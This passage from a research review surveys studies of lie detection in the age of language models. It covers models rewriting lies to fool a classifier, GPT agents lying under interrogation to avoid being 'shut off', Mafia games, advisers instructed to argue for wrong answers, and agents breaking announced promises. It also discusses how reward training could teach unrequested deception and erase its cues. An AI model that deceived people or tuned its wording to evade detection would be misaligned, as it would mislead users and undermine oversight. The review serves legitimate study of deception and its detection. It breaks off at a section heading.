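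Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a real classifier, in which Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) let people overrule or adjust the verdicts of a program that was 69% accurate on its own. Accuracy fell to chance. Reluctance to accuse cannot fully explain this, because it would lead people to overrule only the accusations. Overconfidence probably contributed too. In the study with the fictitious detector, participants who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies tended to depart further from its verdicts.

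## Experiments in which a language model writes for a person

Classifiers detect written lies more accurately than human readers do, so they offer a fairly sensitive test of whether any trace of a lie survives a language model's rewrite. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave short autobiographical stories to people and to Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, and asked them to reword each story until a classifier gave it the opposite label.

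The stories came from Hippocorpus, a collection in which some writers described a recent event from their own lives and others invented a story from a short summary of somebody else's event. The invented stories served as the lies, but their writers made them up on request, so the classifier learned to recognise invention, which is not quite the same as an intention to deceive.

### Rewriting lies and truths

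Each participant had up to ten tries at rewriting one story, and Llama had up to ten for each of its stories. Every rewrite had to keep the story's meaning and stay within 20 words of the original length. After each try, the participant or Llama received the classifier's new verdict and confidence, and stopped once the verdict changed.

Independent raters then checked whether the rewrites still fitted a summary of the original story. Llama's rewrites fitted about as well as the originals, but people's rewrites fitted less well, so the researchers dropped the 70 worst. After other exclusions, they compared 223 rewrites by people with 278 by Llama.

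| Rewriter | Lies that passed as true | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten tries | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, up to ten tries | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama, first try only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama, one plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

People succeeded about half the time, whether they were trying to make a lie pass as true or a truth pass as a lie. Llama succeeded with nearly all the lies but hardly any of the truths.

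When people wanted a lie to look true, they used fewer words about reasoning and raised the story's score for reality monitoring, the theory that real memories are richer in sensations and context. When they wanted a truth to look false, they did the opposite. One participant wrote that a neighbour had "dropped dead" rather than "passed away", hoping to sound callous enough to be taken for a liar. Llama gave both kinds of story higher reality monitoring scores, fewer reasoning words and more complex sentences. These changes help a lie to pass but do little to make a true story look false. Even Llama's best attempts lowered the classifier's confidence in the true stories by only about 9 percentage points on average.

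Llama's changes are signs of truth only in a limited sense. The reality monitoring score adds up words for sensations, places, times, movement and emotion, then subtracts words about reasoning. Llama's rewrites scored higher than the originals mainly because Llama added emotional words, mostly positive ones, and removed reasoning. The rewrites had fewer words for place, time and movement, and they named fewer specific times and quantities. Llama's first version of an invented story about taking a niece out for waffles has a "lovely niece" and ends with a wish to create "lasting memories", neither of which an insurer or a detective could check.

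That version lowered the classifier's confidence that the story was false from 84% to 50.4%, so the classifier still narrowly labeled it false. A participant's plainer rewrite of the same story changed the label to true.

Llama might have succeeded because it could work out what a truthful story looks like, or because its ordinary style happens to resemble one. To separate these explanations, Pfründer and colleagues asked it to paraphrase each story once, without mentioning truth or lies. This alone made 35.4% of the lies pass as true. On average, it reduced the classifier's confidence in its original verdict on a lie by 32 percentage points, compared with 45 points for Llama's first try when told to make the lie look true. Most of the first try's effect therefore came from rewriting of any kind, and a smaller part came from the instruction. The rest of Llama's success came from repeated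 tries with feedback.

Part of the effect could be a statistical artefact. The researchers used only stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle after any change to the text. But the true stories had equally extreme scores, and a plain paraphrase changed the classifier's verdict on fewer than 1% of them.

Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and honest leaves them without a usable representation of deceptive language. Their experiment does not test this, and the paraphrasing result is at least as good evidence for the simpler explanation that this classifier rates a polished style as truthful. Like Llama, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 shifted the verdict much further on lies than on truths, although the gap was smaller for Qwen.

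### How the ranking survived when the verdicts failed

After Llama's rewrites, the classifier was right only 46% of the time, but its AUC was still 0.77. Both can be true because accuracy depends on the classifier's threshold and AUC does not.

Suppose the classifier gives a false story a 10% chance of being true and a true story a 90% chance. If Llama shifts each score by the average amount for its type, the false story rises to about 69% and the true story falls to about 81%. Both scores are over 50%, so the classifier calls both stories true. This happened to most of the lies, and the classifier caught only 9% of them. But the true story still ranks above the false one, so a threshold of 75% would separate them.

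So the rewritten lies still differed from the rewritten truths, although the procedure probably exaggerates the difference. Llama had to stop when the verdict flipped, so it did not raise a lie's score further once it had passed 50%. A liar with the same access to the classifier could keep raising the score. Anyone running the classifier would also have to know that senders were rewriting their messages, and roughly how, before choosing a stricter threshold.

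Rewriting also lowered the AUC from 1 to 0.77. It started at 1 because the rewriters worked only on stories that the classifier had judged correctly and confidently, so every truth in that selection ranked above every lie. The AUC of 0.86 was for the full test set before rewriting, so comparing it with 0.77 understates the loss.

People's rewrites lowered the AUC to 0.59 because they both raised the scores of lies and lowered the scores of truths. People were better attackers than Llama by this measure, but an honest sender has no reason to make a true story look false, and someone who only wants a lie to pass would do better with Llama.

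The experiment used a single classifier, so it is doubtful how far the results apply elsewhere. When Pfründer and colleagues tried the same classifier on hotel reviews, opinions, stated plans and court testimony, its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.61, not far above guessing. The wording it classifies as truthful may therefore be partly peculiar to Hippocorpus. The study also had no human lie judges, so it can't show whether a person would find Llama's versions more believable.

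### Aiming a rewrite at its reader

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025), did include human judges. It used two OpenAI models to rewrite 262 invented stories from Hippocorpus so that they would seem truthful, and left 243 true stories unchanged.

In the first of two experiments, the researchers told GPT-4-turbo to rewrite the lies to appear truthful to humans, but gave it no advice on how. Readers who judged honesty directly could not tell the original lies from the truths, and they rated the rewritten lies as slightly more truthful than the truths (d = 0.25). Other readers rated only how detailed each story was. Their ratings distinguished the original lies from the truths a little (d = 0.30), but did not reliably distinguish the rewritten ones.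 The accuracy of a fine-tuned classifier fell from 78% to 71% after rewriting, while that of a much simpler classifier based on word counts stayed at 64%.

In the second experiment, Kleinberg and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite stories to mislead either human readers or the simple classifier. One set of instructions explained that human readers would treat detail as a sign of truth. The other listed the words that mattered most to the classifier, such as "ago" and "recent", and gave its current score for the story. On the rewrites aimed at human readers, people's ratings of detail no longer separated lies from truths. On those aimed at the classifier, its accuracy fell to 51%. When the researchers swapped the two sets of rewrites, the classifier's accuracy was 63% and people's ratings again separated lies from truths (d = 0.36).

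A liar therefore benefits from knowing who or what will judge the message. Anyone can guess that readers like detail, but it is harder to find out what a bank's software checks for unless the bank lets people resubmit a statement until it passes, which is roughly what the 2026 experiment allowed.

Rewriting also created a new difference between lies and truths. GPT-4-turbo's unguided versions of the lies averaged 206 words, compared with 311 for the true stories (d = 1.34). By the formula given earlier, a judge who looked only at length could have been right about 75% of the time, more often than the fine-tuned classifier. This difference arose because only the lies went through the model, which also means that a reader who could recognise machine text would have caught every lie. If honest writers had used the model too, their stories would presumably have become shorter as well.

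### Spotting machine text

Software can recognise machine text very well under favourable conditions. Pfründer and colleagues used the same 30 measures of wording to train two classifiers to tell rewritten stories from originals. The classifiers were 99% to 100% accurate on Llama's rewrites and 70% to 77% accurate on people's. The study tested only one model on one kind of story, so detectors may not be as accurate on text from an unknown source.

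In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or a language model had written personal profiles for professional, dating and home-rental sites. Some profiles were real, and models customised by the researchers wrote the others. In the three main experiments, people identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers or telling them after each answer whether they were right made no real difference.

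The participants agreed with one another slightly more than expected by chance, so they must have shared some mistaken rules. Many thought that first-person pronouns and talk of family showed a human author, but these were about equally common in human and machine profiles. They were also more likely to suspect a machine when a profile contained grammatical mistakes, long words or unusual word pairs, all of which were more common in the human profiles.

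Some of the readers' rules were correct. Machine-written profiles were more often repetitive or nonsensical, and a simple program that used only other readers' reports of these two faults was right 58.8% of the time. Readers apparently lost the benefit of these weak but useful cues by combining them with misleading ones. In lie detection, by contrast, people seem to rely on roughly the right cues, but the cues are weak.

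Readers' mistaken rules can also be exploited. The researchers trained programs to predict which profiles readers would take for human, then used the programs to select machine-written profiles. Readers judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that a few readers are far better than others at recognizing machine-written text. They paired non-fiction articles from American publications with machine-written articles that had the same titles. Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, identified 57% of the machine-written articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human-written ones. Five people who often used models for writing or editing identified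 93% of the machine-written articles in the same batch and mislabeled only about 4% of the human-written ones.

The researchers found the first of these five by chance, in a small trial, and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four also did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The majority verdict of the five was wrong on one of 300 articles. It remained accurate when the researchers had a model paraphrase its own articles or told the model which giveaways to avoid.

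These readers looked for formulaic sentences and words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed subtler signs, such as experts in one article all talking the same way. Models' writing habits can differ from one model to the next. One of the five readers had learned to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and did well until the articles came from OpenAI's more informal o1-pro. That reader then caught only 17% of the machine-written articles, and none when the model had instructions to avoid the giveaways.

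*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Its 1,054 participants rated news fragments, and their ratings of human text did not differ significantly from their ratings of text from six models. However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the human ones received a proportionate share of the 2,318 ratings, only about 46 ratings concerned human writing, which is too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. The total of 2,318 is also inconsistent with the paper's statement that every participant rated at least five fragments, which would require at least 5,270 ratings.

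The most convincing explanation for why these studies disagree is that their readers had different experience. Russell and colleagues' two groups read the same articles, so the difference between them can't be due to the texts. The crowds in the other studies probably included few people who regularly edited machine prose. In Loth and colleagues' study, participants who said they were more familiar with fake news were better at judging the source, which hints at the same pattern.

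The texts probably matter as well. A full article gives a model more room to repeat its habits than a short profile or a news fragment does. Jakesch and colleagues' models had also been trained further to imitate profiles, whereas Russell and colleagues used unmodified commercial chatbots. That may explain why feedback failed in one study and worked in another. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. People who learned after each pair whether they were right became more accurate. Those who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Readers can probably learn a chatbot's habits if those habits are consistent and somebody tells the readers when they are wrong.

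Readers can also detect a machine from a message's wording when they can't from its substance. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 647 raters mostly could not tell a person's decision in an economic game from a model's. When they also saw written reasons for the decisions, they did better than chance in every game but one. In *A moral Turing test*, people recognised a model's moral judgements more often than chance even after researchers had tried to make them sound more human.

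### Machine-written reviews and human lies

A chatbot's hotel review may say that the bed was comfortable, although the chatbot has never stayed in a hotel. In *Linguistic Markers of Inherently False AI Communication and Intentionally False Human Communication*, Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2024) call such text inherently false and ask whether it resembles the deliberately false hotel reviews that people write.

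ChatGPT's reviews were more analytical, emotional and descriptive than the human ones, and harder to read. These differences let a statistical classifier tell the two kinds of review apart much better than chance. Llama's rewriting changed text in much the same ways, which suggests that these features are common to chatbots generally rather than signs of any particular falsehood.

The comparison includes no honest machine-written reviews. A guest who stayed at the hotel and asked ChatGPT to write up her notes would presumably get much the same emotional, hard-to-read prose, so a website that removed reviews for that style would remove hers along with the fake ones. To find out whether false machine-written reviews differ from honest ones, researchers would need to compare reviews that a model wrote for real guests with reviews it wrote for people who had never stayed there.

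### When honest and dishonest people use the same tool

A machine-written message is more likely to be a lie than other messages only while liars use models more than honest people do. If one message in ten is a lie, and 80% of liars and 40% of honest people use a model, about 18% of the machine-written messages will be lies, compared with about 4% of the others. Once honest people use models as often as liars, even a reader who recognises machine text perfectly learns nothing from it about the sender's honesty. Recognising it may still be useful for other purposes, such as marking essays.

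A reader would then need some difference between the machine-written lies and truths. The best evidence that stories about remembered and invented events can still differ after a model rewrites them comes from Llama's plain paraphrasing, because the model treated both kinds of story alike. The classifier still caught about 65% of the paraphrased lies and cleared 99% of the truths. With equal numbers of each, it would have been right about 82% of the time.

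But this result comes from the stories that were easiest for the classifier to judge, and it had judged all of them correctly before the model rewrote them. Less clear-cut stories might lose more of the difference. The model also started from a complete human draft each time and had to preserve its meaning, so the details the writer had chosen to mention were still there. The tenant who types one line asking for a polite message about Monday's rent gives the model much less. None of these experiments compares honest and dishonest people who make short requests like his.

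The cues that survive may also be weak evidence of intent. If an invented story contains an implausible sequence of events, a faithful paraphrase will contain it too, and a careful reader may notice. But that flaw is in the claim itself, and an honest person with a poor memory could make the same one. According to the feedback argument, leakage would remain in features writers don't monitor, such as small, common words. A model now produces most of those words, in the same general style for honest and deceptive senders.

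Models can also add details that the sender never supplied. In another part of the 2025 study, the researchers told GPT-4-turbo to add details that nobody could check. It added a lake that "shimmered under the moonlight" and some faded brochures in a drawer to an invented story about a couple who rented a log cabin in Italy. Detail is one of the better cues to honesty because liars tend to supply less of it, but here the liar got it without effort. The model might also invent a lake for an honest traveller who asked for a livelier account of a real holiday. A reader who later discovers that there is no lake near the cabin can't tell from this whether the sender invented the trip or just didn't check the draft.

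## Experiments in which a language model is the deceiver

When a model is itself the deceiver, rather than a person's tool, it has different instructions or incentives from an honest model, which could affect its wording. Researchers have tested whether people and programs can detect such a model from its writing.

### Lies, errors and unrequested deception

Suppose a hotel's booking assistant tells a guest that the pool is open when it is closed for repairs. The hotel may have instructed the assistant to hide the closure. The assistant's information may be out of date, making the statement an honest error. Or the hotel may never have mentioned the pool but trained the assistant to maximise bookings, and the assistant may have learned that bad news reduces bookings. The guest could read the same sentence in all three cases.

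*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of persuasion by language models, calls deception "strategic" if it depends on the system's instructions or rewards. An assistant that hides a closure to follow orders or win bookings is strategically deceptive, provided it would tell the truth under other orders or rewards. An assistant that misses the closure because its information is old isn't, because it would make the same mistake whoever gained from it. Researchers can therefore test for strategic deception by changing the instructions or rewards and checking whether the falsehood goes away.

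People have plenty of experience with chatbot errors. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "banal deception" for misleading output that has no motive behind it. In its survey of 220 people about ChatGPT, 54% reported oversimplified information and 42% outdated information. These are impressions rather than measured error rates, but they suggest that a user who catches a chatbot in a falsehood will already have an innocent explanation for it.

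Experimenters usually assign the false answer or the deceptive role themselves, since they then know which model is misleading people.

### An interrogation game at a science festival

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that visitors to an Italian science festival played over three days. Each player questioned two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and tried to identify the one guilty of a misdeed. In one story, somebody had used the festival's email account to insult its organisers; in another, somebody had stolen a university's bank passwords; and in the third, a villain was impersonating a superhero.

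The player could type up to four questions to each agent, and neither agent saw the other's conversation. Each agent was told to convince the player that the other was guilty, so that it would not be shut off itself. The innocent agent had to tell the truth and explain anything it left out. The guilty agent was allowed to lie whenever lying helped.

Players identified the guilty agent in 235 of 415 completed sessions (56.6%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the sessions were independent, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the players probably did a little better than chance.

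The formula for judging pairs converts 56.6% to a d′ of about 0.24, close to the 0.20 for people judging human lies in the laboratory. The tasks differ, however, and nobody has run a direct comparison. Unlike laboratory judges, the festival players could choose their questions, and they got almost three answers from each agent on average. If those advantages helped, GPT-4.1's lies may have been harder to detect than the similar d′ suggests.

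Accuracy was 59.9% for the email story, 55.4% for the bank password story and 46.7% for the superhero story. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the superhero story was harder because the guilty agent was faking an identity as well as lying about events. But these figures cover only the 322 sessions with a recorded story, and the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

### Questions that did not help

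In almost two-thirds of the sessions, the player asked both agents many of the same questions, which let the player compare their answers. This overlap was only slightly greater among players who chose correctly than among those who chose wrongly, and the difference was not significant.

Players who accused an agent directly, for example by telling it that it was lying, were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who did not. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if accusations made no difference. Candussio and colleagues suggest that accusers had already made up their minds and gave the agent a chance to deny the accusation convincingly. Players may also have made accusations when they had no better ideas.

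Asking about specific facts, such as access logs or the time of the break-in, did not help either. Players who did so were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the others. Both agents knew the shared facts of the case, so a guilty agent could discuss them as fluently as an innocent one. The players had no outside records to check, so they could not discover lies in the ways people usually do.

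A few players tried a trick from the riddle in which one guard always lies, another always tells the truth, and a traveller asks either of them what the other would say. The trick depends on the liar lying every time, which the guilty agent didn't have to do. Players were right in 57.1% of the about 28 sessions that included such a question. Asking more questions made no clear difference, and players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time.

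### Differences in how the agents wrote

The guilty agents did write differently. Candussio and colleagues counted several features in 2,269 answers:

| Feature | Innocent agent | Guilty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Hedging expressions per answer | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses per answer | 0.004 | 0.024 |

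The hedges came from a list of 19 Italian expressions, such as the words for "perhaps" and "probably". All the differences except the one for ellipses were statistically significant, but the tests treated answers from the same session as independent, which somewhat overstates the certainty of the results.

A simple statistical classifier that combined length, hedges, question marks and ellipses identified the guilty agent in 75.6% of sessions. That implies a d′ of about 1, roughly four times the players' sensitivity. Questions asked back to the player were the most useful feature, followed by hedges. Always picking the agent that used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

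Even a single answer gave some information about whether an agent was guilty. A judge who saw one answer from an unknown agent, and called the agent guilty if the answer contained a hedge, would be right for 29.8% of the guilty agent's answers and 83.4% of the innocent agent's. With equal numbers of answers from each agent, the judge would be right 56.6% of the time. By coincidence, players who questioned both agents had the same score.

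Candussio and colleagues think the players missed these cues because they were checking the agents' claims, while the cues were in how the agents spoke. That is plausible, but the classifier also had far more experience. It learned from hundreds of sessions labelled with the right answer, while the players had no training and found out who was guilty only after choosing. Some might have learned to notice the questions if they had played many times, as people who often edit machine prose learn to recognise it.

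It is less clear that these cues are leakage. All three guilty prompts instructed the agent to "divert" when the player asked about a particular point, such as how it had sent the email. Asking a question back, the most useful cue, is an ordinary way to change the subject, so it may only show that GPT-4.1 followed its instructions. In two of the stories, the innocent agent's prompt explained what it had been doing at the time, while the guilty agent had to invent an explanation. Having less to say might explain the guilty agent's shorter answers and some of its hedging.

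An experimenter could test for leakage by running the game again without the word "divert", giving both agents an alibi and telling the guilty one not to hedge or ask questions. If a classifier trained on the new sessions still did well, the case for leakage would be much stronger. Until then, the result shows only that these particular liars were detectable, which might help a player but which a better prompt would easily undo.

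The researchers also tested the classifier only on the stories it was trained on, all in Italian and all with the same model. They knew little about the visitors, including their experience with chatbots.

### Mafia games between models and between people

In the game Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the rest are bystanders. Each day everybody talks and votes to eliminate one player, and each night the mafia kills a bystander. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) ran 35 games in which copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o filled all ten roles, two of them mafia. They compared these with 28 games from an existing collection, in which people played by typing.

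The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. It read each game up to the end of a given day, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and named two suspects. The table shows how often it named at least one mafia member, with the number of transcripts in brackets.

| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.4% (35) | 46.4% (28) |
| Day 2 | 51.4% (35) | 57.1% (28) |
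| Day 3 | 68.8% (32) | 73.9% (23) |
| Day 4 | 78.0% (9) | 62.5% (8) |
| Average | 52.3% (111) | 58.6% (87) |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |

The judge named both mafia members in 8.1% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones, compared with less than 3% for random guessing. Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deceives better than people do in this game.

The evidence for that is weak. The averages count each game once for every day it lasted, so the 111 and 87 data points come from only 35 and 28 independent games. The gaps on each of the first three days could easily be due to chance, and Kao and colleagues report no significance test. The judge did better on the GPT-4o games on day four, but that reversal is also weak evidence because it is based on only 17 transcripts. The human games were also slightly smaller on average, which made random guessing more successful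 and accounts for about 2.5 points of the 6.3-point gap.

A bigger problem is that the two sets of transcripts differed so much in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and the human players' averaged 6. The GPT-4o games also had more messages, so a typical one had almost 30,000 words, compared with about 430 for a human game. The judge may have had trouble finding the relevant parts of such a long text.

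Kao and colleagues reply that the judge became more accurate as the games went on and the transcripts grew. But later transcripts also show who died at night, and the mafia kills only bystanders. In a ten-player game, someone who rules out the night's victims and guesses at random among the rest will name at least one mafia member 46% of the time on day three and 52% on day four. The judge still beat these figures, but some of its improvement could have come from knowing who had died rather than from the conversation.

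The judge also used other players' votes and accusations, according to the explanations it gave. Its accuracy therefore depends partly on how well the bystanders reasoned and how innocent they sounded. If GPT-4o's bystanders were as evasive as its mafia, the judge would struggle even if the mafia players were poor liars. A better comparison would put people and models in the same games and limit everyone to messages of similar length.

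### Advisers that argue for the wrong answer

A deceptive model can also do harm by giving bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people come to distrust a model that keeps misleading them.

Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text, for up to five minutes per question. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and was allowed to say false things. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

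The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most informative. The adviser argued for the right answer in all of the first four discussions or in none of them. In the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the student had got right with the most confidence, 95% on average. Half the students, chosen at random, saw the correct answer after each discussion. Some students got a one-line hint from the "LLM Assistant" instead of a conversation. These are the shares who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question:

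| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust a bad adviser. Students who didn't see them were no less likely to believe an adviser that had misled them four times (48%) than one that had been right four times (38%), and the difference was not significant. In an earlier experiment that used questions the students were unsure about and also gave no feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%.

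So four deceptive conversations did not affect whether students believed the fifth. But students were harder to persuade of wrong answers. In the first four conversations without feedback, the adviser persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. With hints, right answers had no such advantage, so something in the conversations must have helped students tell right answers from wrong ones.

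Participants were probably responding to the argument itself. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a true answer was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a false one when the participant started out 90% confident, but only about 1 point more persuasive at 50%. Confidence mainly protected people who were right to begin with. Epistemic vigilance predicts this pattern, since people who know something about a topic can check a claim against what they know. If participants had noticed an involuntary sign of dishonesty in the model's style, it should have helped unsure people as well.

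Students in the third experiment who received no feedback also rated the bad advisers as more deceptive, but kept believing them. Their explicit ratings reflected the deception better than their behaviour did, which is the opposite of unconscious lie detection.

The participants were poor at telling deceit from error. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, students whose adviser had always been wrong rated two explanations on a seven-point scale. They gave 5.7 to the adviser having made mistakes and 5.9 to somebody having instructed it to mislead them. The second explanation was true, and GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when asked to. A person who blames errors might double-check only the answers to difficult questions, which would be little protection against an adviser told to mislead.

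### Differences between true and false arguments

Jones and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.5, to label the tactics in all the conversations. When the advising models argued for a wrong answer, they used less mathematics and more often acknowledged the other person's view before disagreeing. The drop in mathematics may have more to do with the answer being wrong than with any hidden state, since correct calculations seldom support a wrong answer.

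Sometimes the adviser conceded that the other answer was right, even though the researchers had revised its instructions to discourage this. The models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a right one. A concession was therefore excellent evidence that the adviser had been arguing for a wrong answer, but concessions were too rare to help much. Almost half of them concerned one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The adviser had to claim that the starter would reach half its ten-day size on day five, when simple arithmetic gives day nine.

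These concessions resemble leakage, because they revealed what the model was told to hide and continued despite efforts to prevent them. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, made none in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of its false arguments on the questions that remained. GPT-5 also flattered people less often, in 8% of conversations compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. A reader who had learned GPT-4.5's habits would have had to learn GPT-5's separately.

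The fourth experiment also included human advisers, who argued for assigned answers under the same instructions. On the last question, participants accepted the human advisers' answer 65% of the time when it was true and 33% when it was false. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. The gap between true and false answers was larger for human advisers than for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

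Human advisers were least convincing when they argued for a false answer they had initially rejected, succeeding only 26% of the time. They may have found it hard to sound sincere in writing, or to think of arguments for something they did not believe. The second problem affects a model less, because it can produce a fluent argument for either answer.

Participants were far better at recognising a machine than at resisting it. Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 correctly said that their adviser was an AI system. This was partly because participants were inclined to answer "AI", as did 53% of those who had talked to a person. Even so, they could still distinguish machines from people, with a d′ of about 1.5. But they could not infer from this whether the adviser was arguing for the truth.

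### Explanations for false verdicts

The hints in Jones and colleagues' experiment persuaded far fewer people than the conversations did. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that explanations likewise persuaded people more than bare verdicts did. They asked 589 people to rate news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict on each headline, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating.

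A false verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly less affected. Explanations that did not logically support their verdict were less convincing, so people paid some attention to the reasoning.

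Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that these may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is. A simpler possibility is that ratings could move further towards the wrong answer than towards the right one. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. If most people started out leaning towards the right answer, deceptive explanations would produce larger changes even if they were no better written.

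The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, but the experiment was not a good test of whether the model leaked cues to deception. GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing sentences that began "This is true because" or "This is false because" for every headline, and the researchers called a completion deceptive if it supported the wrong verdict. Like Grover in the news experiment, the model had no separate instruction to deceive. The final set also contained only 28 explanations of each kind, selected for quality, so a modest difference in style could have gone unnoticed.

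### Newer models and deception without instructions

Newer models have superseded GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, and GPT-3 is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5, the newest model that Jones and colleagues used as an adviser, dates from August 2025. The percentages in these experiments therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for models released in 2026, which may be more convincing or behave differently. Concessions disappeared in GPT-5, which suggests that some cues fade as models get better at following instructions, but that is a single comparison between two models.

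The results also may not apply to deception that nobody asked for. Jones and Bergen list three reasons why a model might appear to deceive: it may have learned from deceptive text in its training data, its later training may have rewarded deception, or it may be following instructions in the prompt. The festival game and the advice experiments tested only the third. Their instructions may have produced some of the cues, as the word "divert" probably did. A booking assistant that had learned to hide a closed pool would have no such word in its prompt.

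Training could also remove cues. If an assistant gets a reward whenever a guest books, wording that makes guests suspicious will lead to less reward, and the model should learn to avoid it. Animals face a similar pressure to conceal their intentions from rivals. The reward would not discourage cues that guests overlook, so a classifier might still detect them.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) comes closer to deception without instructions. It examines games in which agents publicly announce a move and then choose one. Across nine models, it collects 20,428 cases in which the choice differed from the announcement, and it attributes these broken promises to self-interest. The total leaves out the promises that agents kept, so it doesn't show how often they broke them. Some agents may also have announced a move sincerely and then changed their minds, which would make them unreliable but not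 deceptive.

To separate these cases, another model, GPT-5.1, read each agent's written reasoning and rated its awareness of the deception from 1 to 5. An agent scored 4 if it used a word such as "lie" or "betray". It scored 5 if it mentioned that nobody could observe its choice, mentioned that others might break their word too, or reasoned in terms of game theory. An agent could therefore score 5 for an ordinary analysis of the game without considering that it was misleading anyone. Some companies also filter their models' reasoning before releasing it. The ratings concern the agent's reasoning and not the wording of its announcement, so even accurate ratings would not show whether the other players could have predicted the broken promise.

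## Field evidence from hiring and fraud

Readers use a text to judge more than the writer's honesty. An employer reading job applications wants to know which applicants are able and which bothered to read the advertisement. Someone who gets an email from a bank may wonder whether the bank really wrote it. Language models affect these judgements too, and researchers can study them in real decisions as well as in the laboratory.

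A fraudster who poses as a British bank but writes clumsy English reveals something he would rather hide, so his mistakes are leakage. An applicant who tailors her letter to one job sends a deliberate signal. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why an employer might believe such a signal. If the effort is easier for able workers than for others, the able will find it worthwhile and most others won't, even though anyone could make it.

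### Tailored applications before ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this kind of signal on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs with a price and a brief written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

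Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score each proposal from 0 to 18. Five of its nine criteria concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had evidently read the post and understood the task. These counted double, but a worker got no credit for them if the proposal was almost identical to another he had sent. The other four criteria covered general quality, including clear English. The site also recorded how long each worker took to apply after opening the post, which averaged about a minute and a half before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

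In that period, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average price was $149. Employers had good reason to care about the score, because among the workers they hired, those who scored three points higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Effort explained much of this link, which weakened by 41% once Galdin and Silbert accounted for the time spent on the application. Individual workers also scored higher on the applications they spent longer on.

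Employers valued the tailoring, but the four general criteria together had no significant effect on whom they chose. So they later lost mainly a signal that took effort to produce, rather than the involuntary traces in a person's grammar.

### What changed when a tool wrote the letters

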